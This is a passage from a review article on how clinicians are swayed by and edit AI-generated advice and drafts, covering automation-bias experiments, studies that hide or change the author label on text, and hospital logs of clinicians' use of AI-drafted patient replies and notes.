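| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for the model's wrong answer almost never gave up their own correct one, but those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer did so in 15 of 23 cases. With a supportive citation, they were nearly as willing to change their minds when the model was wrong as when it was right.

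Physicians have some reason to take citations into account. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A physician who trusts supported answers will therefore usually be right, but the remaining errors are the hardest to catch because they come with a passage about the right disease or drug that doesn't establish the answer.

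The fall from 92% to 34.8% rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which answers had convincing citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so being partly persuaded by the answer may have led them to rate the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, citations that contradict them, or no citations. That would show how much of the effect comes from the citations themselves.

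The order of the steps could also matter, since people sometimes change an answer just because they get a second look. This seems to have been rare when the physician's first answer was correct. Physicians abandoned a correct answer in six of the 473 decisions where CORA agreed with them, compared with 17 of the 48 where CORA was wrong.

This experiment also can't measure differences between individual reviewers, because the 46 physicians had only 48 opportunities to resist wrong advice, about one each on average. A physician who gave in once may be easily led or may have seen an especially misleading passage.

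### Experience and training

Experiments can sometimes tell groups of clinicians apart even if they can't tell individuals apart. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested category on each image came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

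| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct. They differed noticeably only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the images wrong. A department that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would therefore have missed the effect of experience.

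A newer study found a larger gap between groups. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases. The residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of viewing the images. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. The researchers made two versions of every case, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and randomized which version each resident saw.

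Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. They recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, 77.3% of the time when given suitable estimates but only 45.3% of the time when given wrong ones. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Their accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%, although with a group this small, the true fall could be as large as about 11 points.

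When asked how confident they were in the estimates, from 1 to 5, the senior residents gave a median of 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. The junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. The senior residents' ratings fit calibrated trust better than general suspicion of AI.

Part of the juniors' problem was a lack of knowledge. When the case was cancer and the estimate was suitable, they still chose the right group of BI-RADS categories only 44% of the time. A resident who can't work out the answer has little basis for rejecting a wrong estimate. More training might protect people mainly by teaching them radiology, without changing their attitude to machines.

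But ignorance doesn't explain every error. When the estimate was wrong but residents had categorized the findings correctly, 19.4% of their recommendations still followed the estimate. These residents had apparently read the evidence correctly and then deferred to the machine when deciding what to do, as Skitka had suggested could happen.

Fourth-year residents resisted wrong advice much better than very experienced radiologists had in the mammography experiment, but the tasks were quite different. A written report already puts the suspicious features into words, which makes a contradictory estimate easier to notice, while a mammogram can be ambiguous. Dratsch and colleagues had also built up the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions. In the residents' study, half of the estimates were wrong, often wildly, so an attentive resident would soon have learned to doubt them. Comparing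 groups within each study is therefore more informative than comparing the two studies.

### Time pressure

Clinicians often say they skim drafts because they lack time, and one experiment varied the time available. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first without help and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI was a working system with no planted errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

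The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without help was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

This 7% can't be compared directly with the third of correct answers that the dermatologists gave up, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. Counted the same way, the dermatology figure would be 17 of 736, or 2.3%. By that measure, the pathologists gave up correct judgments more often than the dermatologists did.

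The 7% may include some ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 27% one week might estimate 23% two weeks later, and so cross the cutoff, without any influence from the AI. A group that made both estimates without AI help would have shown how often this happens.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the final estimates in these cases were further from the true percentage. The experiment recorded only about 40 reversals, so it could have missed a moderate increase. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Other research on time pressure is mixed, and some studies have found less reliance on automation in urgent situations.

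Percentages make partial reliance visible in a way that a yes-or-no decision cannot. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression based on the same idea and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. An expert can therefore move toward a wrong estimate without adopting it. Similarly, a physician editing a draft might make a bad recommendation slightly more cautious but keep it.

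Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Relying on the AI less isn't the same as judging better when to rely on it, because a pathologist who ignores all advice avoids the AI's errors but also loses its corrections. Among the studies of experience, the breast-imaging study gives the clearest sign of well-placed trust, because the senior residents' confidence depended on whether the estimate was right.

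### From diagnostic advice to drafts

Only the study of patient messages tested a group of clinicians on planted errors in drafts. The others concerned diagnoses, treatment questions, risk estimates or cell counts. They all found that wrong output pulls clinicians toward wrong decisions, which should hold for drafts too. The percentages may not carry over, partly because the share of wrong output varied so much between studies.

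| Task | Share of the output that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Editing replies to patients | 4 of 18 drafts (22%) |
| Diagnosing written cases, faulty-advice group | 3 of 6 cases (50%) |
| Answering dermatology questions | 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%) |
| Categorizing mammograms | 12 of 40 images (30%), after ten correct suggestions |
| Managing written breast-imaging cases | half of the assessments |
| Estimating tumor cells | substantial errors on about half of the images |

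If reviewers grow less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable, they may catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic where faults are rare. But a clinician responsible for a real patient may check more carefully than a volunteer in a simulation. The one-third of errors that the primary care physicians caught could therefore be higher or lower than the share caught in everyday work.

Errors in drafts are probably harder to notice than wrong diagnostic advice, other things being equal. Diagnostic advice usually consists of one claim, which the physician knows they must accept or reject. In the dermatology and pathology studies, the clinicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's. A reviewer reading a draft may have formed no opinion, and a single wrong sentence can appear among twenty correct ones. Errors in drafts may be easier to verify once noticed, since a quick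 look at the record can settle a date or a dose but not a difficult diagnosis.

How well the findings transfer therefore depends on the type of error. The reply that mistook ketoacidosis for a stomach bug was in effect a wrong diagnosis inside a draft, so the trial by Qazi and colleagues is directly relevant. Clinical experience should also help physicians catch such an error. Catching a misspelled drug name is proofreading, and there is no obvious reason why a senior physician should be better at that than a junior one.

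The closest parallel for omissions is an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The same readers saw the same cases both ways, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that a missing prompt can make people less likely to look. Similarly, a clinician who would have remembered the blood test when writing alone could miss it when editing a draft that leaves it out.

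These effects may not be specific to AI. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Clinicians might therefore approve a colleague's faulty draft as readily as an AI's.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many of the model's own errors reviewers miss. Suppose a panel reviews 200 drafts and finds 12 real errors. If it also caught a third of the errors that researchers planted in those drafts, the total number of real errors is probably nearer 36. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If the model regularly leaves out the blood test and the researchers planted only wrong doses, the catch rate for doses doesn't apply to the missing test. The researchers would have to discover that omission some other way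 before they could plant it.

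## Comparisons that hide or reveal that a machine wrote the text

Planting errors in drafts tests whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether they would mark down a sound draft just because a machine wrote it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. A score of 5 out of 10 meant a draft matched the physician's own manual reports. The physicians' average scores were 5.31, 5.00 and 4.28, and the researchers attribute the differences to "individual tolerance for AI-generated text rather than systematic model errors".

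The study can't support that explanation. Its statistics imply that each physician reviewed a separate set of eight cases, so no two rated the same draft. The physician with the lowest average may have had harder cases, may be strict about everyone's writing, or may write better reports and so have a higher standard for a 5. Differences between reviewers are also no evidence against a systematic model error, which could be present in all 24 drafts. Treatment recommendations had the lowest average (4.42) of the 12 qualities the physicians scored, which could reflect a weakness of the model.

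### Hiding the source and changing the label

In a hidden-source study, reviewers rate human and machine text without knowing which is which. If the machine text scores lower, the reason is probably something in the text, such as an error or a stiff tone. In a changed-label study, all reviewers rate the same text, but half read that a clinician wrote it and half that an AI did. Because the words are identical, a difference in average scores beyond chance must come from the label.

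Researchers can also combine the two designs. *Man vs. machine* (2026) gave readers a blog post about food research, written by either a researcher or ChatGPT, and told them truthfully or falsely who wrote it. The invented scores below show what researchers could learn from such a study of replies to patients.

| | Label names a clinician | Label names an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's reply | 3.4 | 3.1 |
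| Model's reply | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Here the model's text scores 0.3 points higher than the clinician's under either label, and the AI label lowers the score by 0.3 points whoever wrote the text. A study that labeled every reply truthfully would score both at 3.4 and find no difference, although both the text and the label affected the scores.

Tolerance for machine-written text therefore depends on both how the text reads and how the reader feels about a machine writing it. Dr Costa, who thought the cough reply sounded like a leaflet, would mark it down even without knowing the source, while a colleague who objects on principle to machines writing to patients would do so only after learning or guessing that a machine was involved. Readers can't tell these reactions apart in many published ratings. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* found that of 142 studies,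 41 reported hiding the source, 20 did not hide it, and most of the rest gave no information.

### Sixteen physicians and 344 ratings

*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* is a hidden-source study from New York University, published by Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues in July 2024. Sixteen primary care physicians rated replies to real patient messages, some written by GPT-4 through Epic's drafting tool and others by physicians, nurses and frontline staff. The raters gave 175 ratings to AI drafts and 169 to human replies.

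| | Human replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.53 |
| Communication style (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.70 |
| Preferred to starting from a blank page | 65% | 69% |
| Average length in words | 65.4 | 90.5 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 6.5 | 8.1 |

Only the differences in communication style and reading level were statistically significant. Among the replies they scored low for style, the physicians called 13 of 27 AI drafts too wordy, compared with 7 of 40 human replies. But they objected to the tone of 18 of those human replies and only 3 of the AI drafts. They preferred the style of the AI drafts overall, despite the wordiness that people often associate with machines.

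The physicians hardly agreed with one another. The intraclass correlation was 0.11 for information quality, 0.094 for style and 0.012 for whether a draft was usable. They judged about two-thirds of the replies usable. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 56% of the time, and a coefficient of 0.012 implies almost the same rate of agreement.

The source of the reply did not explain the low agreement, so reviewers can disagree this much without being told that a machine wrote anything. The Essen oncologists knew that a model had written their letters, but the New York results suggest that they might have disagreed widely even if they hadn't known.

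The coefficients are imprecise because only 86 of the 243 replies had more than one reviewer. They also count differences in severity as disagreement. The 16 physicians volunteered from a mailing list of 1,189 addresses and may not be typical. The researchers excluded messages that a reviewer could not assess without outside information, such as laboratory values. A draft that, like the reply about the cough, failed to mention a missing blood test could easily have received top marks.

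Later studies that hid the source of the text have favored machines in some cases and people in others. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Blankson, 2026), 52 physicians ranked answers to medical questions from Reddit. GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician-written one in 118 of 150 comparisons. Ashok Reddy and colleagues found the reverse for consultation notes, according to HealthDay (2026). They compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a recording with background noise, where people averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. The quality of the particular texts probably matters more than a general dislike of machine prose, which can't explain both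 results.

Editing can also change how readers rate AI text. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care without knowing the source. For empathy, an estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher when a physician had revised an AI draft, compared with 43% when a physician wrote the text alone and 42% when the AI text was unedited.

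### When reviewers guess the author

Reviewers can still guess who wrote a text when the source is hidden. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, 49 health professionals at the University of Pennsylvania rated 20 replies, ten by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors, and guessed who had written each one. They recognized 73% of the machine's replies, but much of that success came from how often they guessed "machine", since they also attributed half of the doctors' replies to it. Overall, they were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

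People who were good at guessing whether a machine wrote the replies did not rate them significantly differently from the others (p = 0.13). This is weak evidence that recognition makes no difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported statistic corresponds to a gap in ratings of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which would matter if real. The test also compared people rather than replies, so it can't show whether participants gave lower marks to the replies they suspected were machine-written.

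In the Swedish study *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 mental health clinicians rated answers to letters from a newspaper advice column. Experts had written half of the answers and GPT-4 the other half. When the clinicians guessed whether an expert or GPT-4 had written an answer, they were right 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

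| Average score (1 to 5) | Actually by AI | Actually by an expert | Believed to be by AI | Believed to be by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret the last two columns as a bias toward experts. But nobody randomly assigned the clinicians' beliefs about who wrote each answer, and a clinician who finds an answer cold may conclude that a machine wrote it. The empathy ratings under the two beliefs differ by about 1.9 standard deviations, far more than in experiments with lay readers that changed only the label, so many clinicians probably guessed that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it.

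In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) asked 100 clinicians to rate short descriptions of invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Language models wrote all the descriptions, but from different instructions. One version of the instructions contained only basic facts such as age, occupation and type of trauma, while another added sample statements about symptoms and a diagram of how the patient's memories, fears and coping habits sustained one another.

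Clinicians suspected AI in 77.8% of the basic descriptions and 14.7% of the detailed ones. They also rated the detailed ones more than a point higher for clarity, relevance and importance, on scales from 1 to 3. Since the researchers assigned the descriptions at random and a machine had written all of them, the content must have changed both the ratings and the guesses. Prejudice may still have lowered some scores in the Swedish study, but we can't tell how much from the link between guesses and ratings.

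### What happens when only the label changes

No experiment appears to have randomly varied the author named on a clinical draft and asked clinicians to rate it. The experiment in which physicians followed wrong advice as readily from an AI as from a human expert comes close, but it didn't measure what they thought of the writing.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers in two stages. They knew in the first stage that a model had answered their questions, but did not know the source of the answers in the second. The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both stages. However, the questions differed between stages, and the physicians operated the models themselves only in the first. These differences could have hidden an effect of knowing that a model wrote the answers.

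In a larger experiment, *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to one of three descriptions of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. The clinicians then rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| Physician in the description | Average rating | Standard deviation |
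|---|---|---|
| Used no generative AI | 5.93 | 1.24 |
| Used it to verify a decision | 4.99 | 1.67 |
| Used it as the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 1.62 |

Using AI for verification lowered the rating by about 0.6 standard deviations, and using it as the main tool lowered it by about 1.5. These effects are large, but the ratings measure opinions of a colleague's conduct. A clinician could think less of a physician who relies on a model for decisions and still judge the model's prose fairly. The same participants rated AI somewhat favorably, on average, for helping to make assessments accurate.

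The clinicians also disagreed more when the description mentioned AI. If the points each clinician took off for AI use were unrelated to the rating they would otherwise have given, the extra spread implies that this penalty had a standard deviation of about 1 point. The average penalty for using AI for verification was 0.94 points, so some clinicians would then have imposed none and others 2 points or more. This estimate is rough because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary, which may have compressed the scores for the physician who used no AI.

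### Lay readers and other kinds of text

Experiments that change the label on health advice have mostly used lay readers, and their effects are smaller. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the same advice scored 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy and 0.28 lower for reliability with an AI label than with a human label. Comprehensibility scores did not change. A label naming both a human and an AI lowered the scores about as much as one naming only an AI, so telling patients that a clinician reviewed a draft may not remove the penalty.

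In the New York study, the AI drafts' advantage in style was also about 0.27 standard deviations. If clinicians reacted to an AI label as these lay readers did, labeling the drafts could have canceled most of that advantage.

The effect of an AI label also depends on what it is compared with. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared an AI label with no label and found no significant difference on any of five measures, with effects from −0.03 to 0.14 standard deviations. Readers may give extra credit to a named human expert but rate an AI not much lower than an unknown author.

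In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice modestly more credible when the label named a licensed nurse than when it named an AI. Whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger effect on its credibility.

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, lay people also rated physicians who used AI lower, but only slightly. Among 1,276 US adults, the average competence rating was 3.85 for a physician described with no mention of AI and 3.58 for one who used it to plan treatment, a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins reacted more strongly, although the two studies used different descriptions and scales.

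The label experiment most like reviewing a draft is *Human or machine?*, in which participants edited translated texts and rated their quality. They gave texts with an AI label an average of 12.35 out of 15, compared with 13.67 for texts with a human label, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. They also made more revisions to texts with an AI label (7.48 compared with 6.35).

The extra revisions could reflect lower tolerance or closer checking. If clinicians reacted the same way, an AI label might lead them to rewrite good sentences, or to open the record and find a wrong dose. Adding planted errors to a changed-label study would help distinguish the two. More corrected errors under the AI label would suggest closer checking, and more changes to sound sentences would suggest lower tolerance.

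Measuring one clinician's reaction to the label would be harder. Suppose a clinician rates 20 drafts under each label, and the scores vary from draft to draft with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the overall spread in the New York study. The estimated effect of the label then has a standard error of 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 20), or 0.38 points, which is about the size of the label effects found among lay readers when converted to this scale. With 200 drafts per label, the standard error would fall to 0.12 points, but few clinicians would agree to rate 400 drafts.

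### How well individuals recognize machine text

Reviewers who can recognize machine text may react to its source even when a study hides that source. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) tested eight urologists on 60 research abstracts in a crossed design. For each of 15 studies, the set included the published abstract and three written by different language models. The urologists recognized 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. Recognition of the AI abstracts ranged by model from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 56.8% for GPT-5.5.

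The eight reviewers agreed on which abstracts came from a machine no more than chance would predict (a kappa of −0.009). If three or four of them had been reliable detectors, their agreement would have raised the kappa noticeably above zero. Reviewers' confidence did not predict their accuracy either. A reviewer's statement that a draft "sounds like AI" is therefore weak evidence about who wrote it, though it may still be useful evidence about its style.

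Smaller studies suggest that individuals differ in how well they distinguish machine-written from human-written text, but they tested each person on too few texts to measure this skill well. In *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, three orthopedic residents correctly classified 19%, 28.5% and 57.1% of 21 abstracts. A reader from outside orthopedics got 76.2%. The lowest score, four out of 21, is well below what guessing would normally produce. That resident may have noticed real differences between the abstracts but misjudged which were the machine's.

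In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, graders of medical students' essay-style answers identified the source 53% of the time, and only one grader classified every answer correctly. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports that most of 32 experienced clinicians picked out the machine-written case report in no more than three of five pairs. That is a lenient test of whether machine text passes as human, because a clinician with a 70% chance of choosing correctly in each pair would still get three or fewer right almost half the time.

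None of these studies specifically recruited heavy chatbot users. Someone who reads model output every day may recognize its patterns much better than the typical participant did.

### Whether familiarity makes reviewers more tolerant

Recognizing machine text is different from tolerating it. A clinician who has read hundreds of drafts may spot the standard sympathetic opening at once and no longer mind it, or may find it more irritating each time. The same clinician could also come to trust the facts more while losing patience with the style, and these changes could cancel out in an overall rating.

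There is little evidence on which of these happens with clinicians. In the Pennsylvania study, good guessers did not rate replies significantly differently. But guessing ability is only an indirect sign of experience, and 76% of participants reported no or unknown experience with AI tools in medicine.

Blankson found that physicians with less than five years in practice and those with more than 15 both preferred the models' answers to other physicians' answers. But years in practice don't measure experience with chatbots. A young surgeon may have used them far more than an older one, or not at all.

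Comparing frequent users with other clinicians would not show whether using AI changes how they rate its text, because people who already like AI text are more likely to use it often. A better study would randomly give some clinicians a drafting tool for several months and have everyone rate the same mix of human and AI replies before and after. Ratings of the human replies would show whether reviewers had become more lenient about all writing. Separate scores for style and willingness to send would also help, since experienced users might rate the style lower but be willing to send more of the drafts.

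## What clinicians do with drafts in daily work and what they say about them

Hospital record systems log whether a clinician starts a reply from the AI draft or from a blank page, how much the sent text differs from the draft, and how long the clinician takes. Unlike most rating studies, these logs cover clinicians answering their own patients. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analyzed 16 weeks of logs from a Dutch university hospital. The 100 physicians sent 919 replies and started 529 of them (58%) from the draft. But by one measure of word overlap, they kept at least a tenth of the draft in only 227 of the 919 replies (25%).

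| Specialty | Replies | Started from the draft | Kept at least a tenth of it (share of all replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopedics | 27 | 100% | 41% |
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 60% |
| Gynecology | 108 | 69% | 19% |
| Nephrology | 68 | 44% | 29% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 11% |

Gynecologists started from the draft more often than nephrologists but kept its text less often. Starting from a draft takes one click, so some physicians may have done it by mistake. All specialties used the same prompts, which may have suited some types of question better than others. The physicians sent only about nine replies each, so one or two frequent users could have determined a specialty's figure.

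The one-quarter figure is probably too low. On a second measure, the typical word overlap with the draft was 58% in the 302 replies below the cutoff, compared with 16% when physicians started from a blank page.

An earlier pilot at Stanford found much lower use. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians for five weeks in 2023. On average, a clinician started from the draft in 20% of the replies for which one was available. The Dutch physicians may have been keener to use the drafts, because they had chosen to complete a course to get access, whereas Stanford had enrolled clinicians from two divisions unless they opted out.

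Clinicians at Stanford varied widely in how often they used drafts, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Part of that variation is chance, because some clinicians sent only a few replies. But the physicians and advanced practice clinicians in primary care each had about 78 replies with a draft available, and their mean use was 15%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. If they had all been equally likely to use a draft, chance would have produced a standard deviation of roughly 4 points over that many replies. Most of the variation among them therefore comes from differences between the clinicians or the messages they received.

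Which specialty used drafts more also depends on how researchers average the figures. If every clinician counts equally, the equivalent group in gastroenterology used drafts more often than primary care (24% versus 15%), but if every reply counts equally, it used them less often (9% versus 13%).

Draft use did not rise steadily in later pilots. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, 30 primary care physicians used 11% of the 21,073 drafts they saw between September 2023 and August 2024, and their use declined over time. The review by Hu and colleagues includes a pilot in which use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but nurses had joined during that period. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. All of these pilots used models that were surpassed long ago, so clinicians might use more of the drafts from current models.

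Clinicians also differ widely in how much they edit the visit notes that AI scribes draft. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The vendor supplied this share for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, so some physicians' averages may be based on very few notes.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by editing habits. Most (175) were moderate editors, but 28 edited far more heavily. The heavy editors removed an average of 133 everyday health terms and 142 clinical terms, compared with 17 and 19 for the moderate editors. Because they removed clinical terms as well as everyday ones, they seem to have cut or restructured the notes rather than simply replaced lay words with medical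 ones. Editing habits did not differ significantly by specialty, which suggests that they are partly personal.

### What an edit or its absence means

A clinician may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they did not read it properly. Physicians left 15% of the 960 scribe notes unchanged. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and verified faults in 28% to 97% of the notes they sampled, depending on the standard. If faults are anywhere near as common in other products, some of the unchanged notes probably contained them too.

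The number of words a clinician changes in a draft is also a poor guide to how much the edit matters. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a draft from a pilot in San Diego that offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose of a drug because the pharmacy had it in stock. The physician kept most of the wording, including the good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a concern that the dose was fairly high. This changed the most important decision in the draft, though by word count it would be classed as lightly edited.

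Some measures don't count edits. The Dutch study's "words adjusted" figure compares only the lengths of the draft and the sent reply, so a complete rewrite of the same length would count as no change.

Researchers have therefore begun to classify edits by reason. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) groups all changes a clinician makes for the same reason into one "atomic edit". A language model compares the text before and after editing, separates the edits, and labels each one, for example as correcting a factual error or an omission. These labels are more informative than a word count, but the model has to infer the clinician's reason from the text. If a clinician replaces a sentence that is stiff and slightly wrong, the text may not show which problem prompted the change.

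*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians edited drafts for clinical, legal and workflow reasons. Those whose notes faced more scrutiny over billing and liability reported spending more effort on corrections and on rewriting text to fit their specialty's norms. A clinician who adds a sentence to satisfy an insurer may not have found an error, and a colleague whose notes face less scrutiny might leave the same draft alone.

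When many clinicians edit drafts in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be something in the drafts. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced parts of AI notes added hedging, such as "possible" or "likely", more often than they removed it. The drafts may have sounded too certain, or clinicians may share a habit of writing cautiously. The balance between adding and removing hedging differed significantly between scribe vendors, which suggests that the software contributed, although clinicians who used different products may also have seen different patients.

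### What the time records can show

In the Dutch study, physicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last opening the message and starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who chose a blank page. Those who kept draft text then spent less time writing (74 seconds compared with 88), and the total times did not differ significantly. The physicians chose when to use a draft, so the types of message may also have differed between the two groups.

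The San Diego pilot gives better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and tracked 70 colleagues who never got them. Access to drafts increased reading time by an estimated 21.8% (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time did not change significantly.

Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians may have spent the extra reading time looking for invented content, but they also had more to read. In the group that got drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. The two drafts printed in full in the study are 103 and 160 words long, and at a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, even the shorter one takes around 26 seconds to read. Many physicians must therefore have skimmed the drafts, ignored them or finished reading after they had clicked to start a reply.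 The logs don't show which of these happened, or whether anyone compared the draft with the patient's record.

### Estimating how much a clinician would edit

If a clinician rewrites most of a draft, the draft may be bad, or the clinician may simply have wanted to write something else. A study at Dartmouth helps to separate these explanations by asking how well one clinician's reply would serve as another's draft. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared model drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. They used three sets of patient messages:

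- 300 real messages that four experienced nurses answered with ample time
- 100 partly synthetic messages that a primary care physician answered under similar conditions
- 300 real messages with the replies that 196 clinicians had actually sent

For each sentence in the clinician's reply, a specially trained language model looked for content in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite to convey the same meaning. If it found some, that counted as a match, and if not, the clinician would have to add the sentence. Any draft sentences left over at the end counted as deletions. On 50 test cases, this model made the same decision about a match as the human annotators 96% of the time. The researchers then calculated a score from 0 to 1:

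content score = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose a clinician wants to send five sentences to the woman with the cough, and the draft has ten. Two of the clinician's sentences have a match in the draft, so the clinician has to add three and delete eight. The score is 4 ÷ (4 + 3 + 8), or 0.27.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in the clinician's edits. This is correct only if the alternative is to delete the whole draft and then write the reply. In the example, that would take 15 changes (ten sentences deleted and five written), and using the draft reduces them to 11. But a clinician who starts from a blank page writes only five sentences, so whether the draft saves work depends on how much easier it is to delete a sentence than to write one.

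### When a colleague's reply is the draft

The researchers also had a physician and two nurses answer the same 40 messages. They treated each clinician's reply as a draft for each of the other two and scored it the same way as a model's draft.

| Source of the draft | Share of the clinician's reply already in the draft | Share of the draft the clinician would keep | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
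| Another clinician | 25% | 26% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with common themes | 43% | 20% | 0.26 |

By this measure, a clinician would delete about three-quarters of a colleague's reply and still have to write three-quarters of their own reply. Heavy editing alone is therefore not evidence of model errors, because clinicians would edit a competent colleague's reply about as heavily. A hospital that finds its clinicians deleting 80% of the text in AI drafts should compare that figure with the 74% they would delete from a colleague's reply.

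One patient in the study wrote that over-the-counter medicines were not relieving her seasonal allergies and asked for something stronger or an appointment. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medicines she had tried and what had helped. Another asked about fever, shortness of breath and recent changes to her medicines, then told her to call for an appointment. Neither reply contains an obvious mistake, but turning one into the other would take extensive editing.

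The model's draft covered more of what the clinician wanted to say than a colleague's did, but it also contained more that the clinician would remove, so the similar scores don't mean that the model writes as well as a colleague. The score also counts a dangerous instruction and an unnecessary pleasantry as one deletion each.

The score probably overstates how much clinicians would edit in practice, because it assumes they want to send exactly the reply they would have written alone. A busy clinician might well leave in a harmless sentence they would not have thought of. In the Dutch study, when physicians kept at least a tenth of the draft by the first measure, the typical word overlap was 86% by the second measure.

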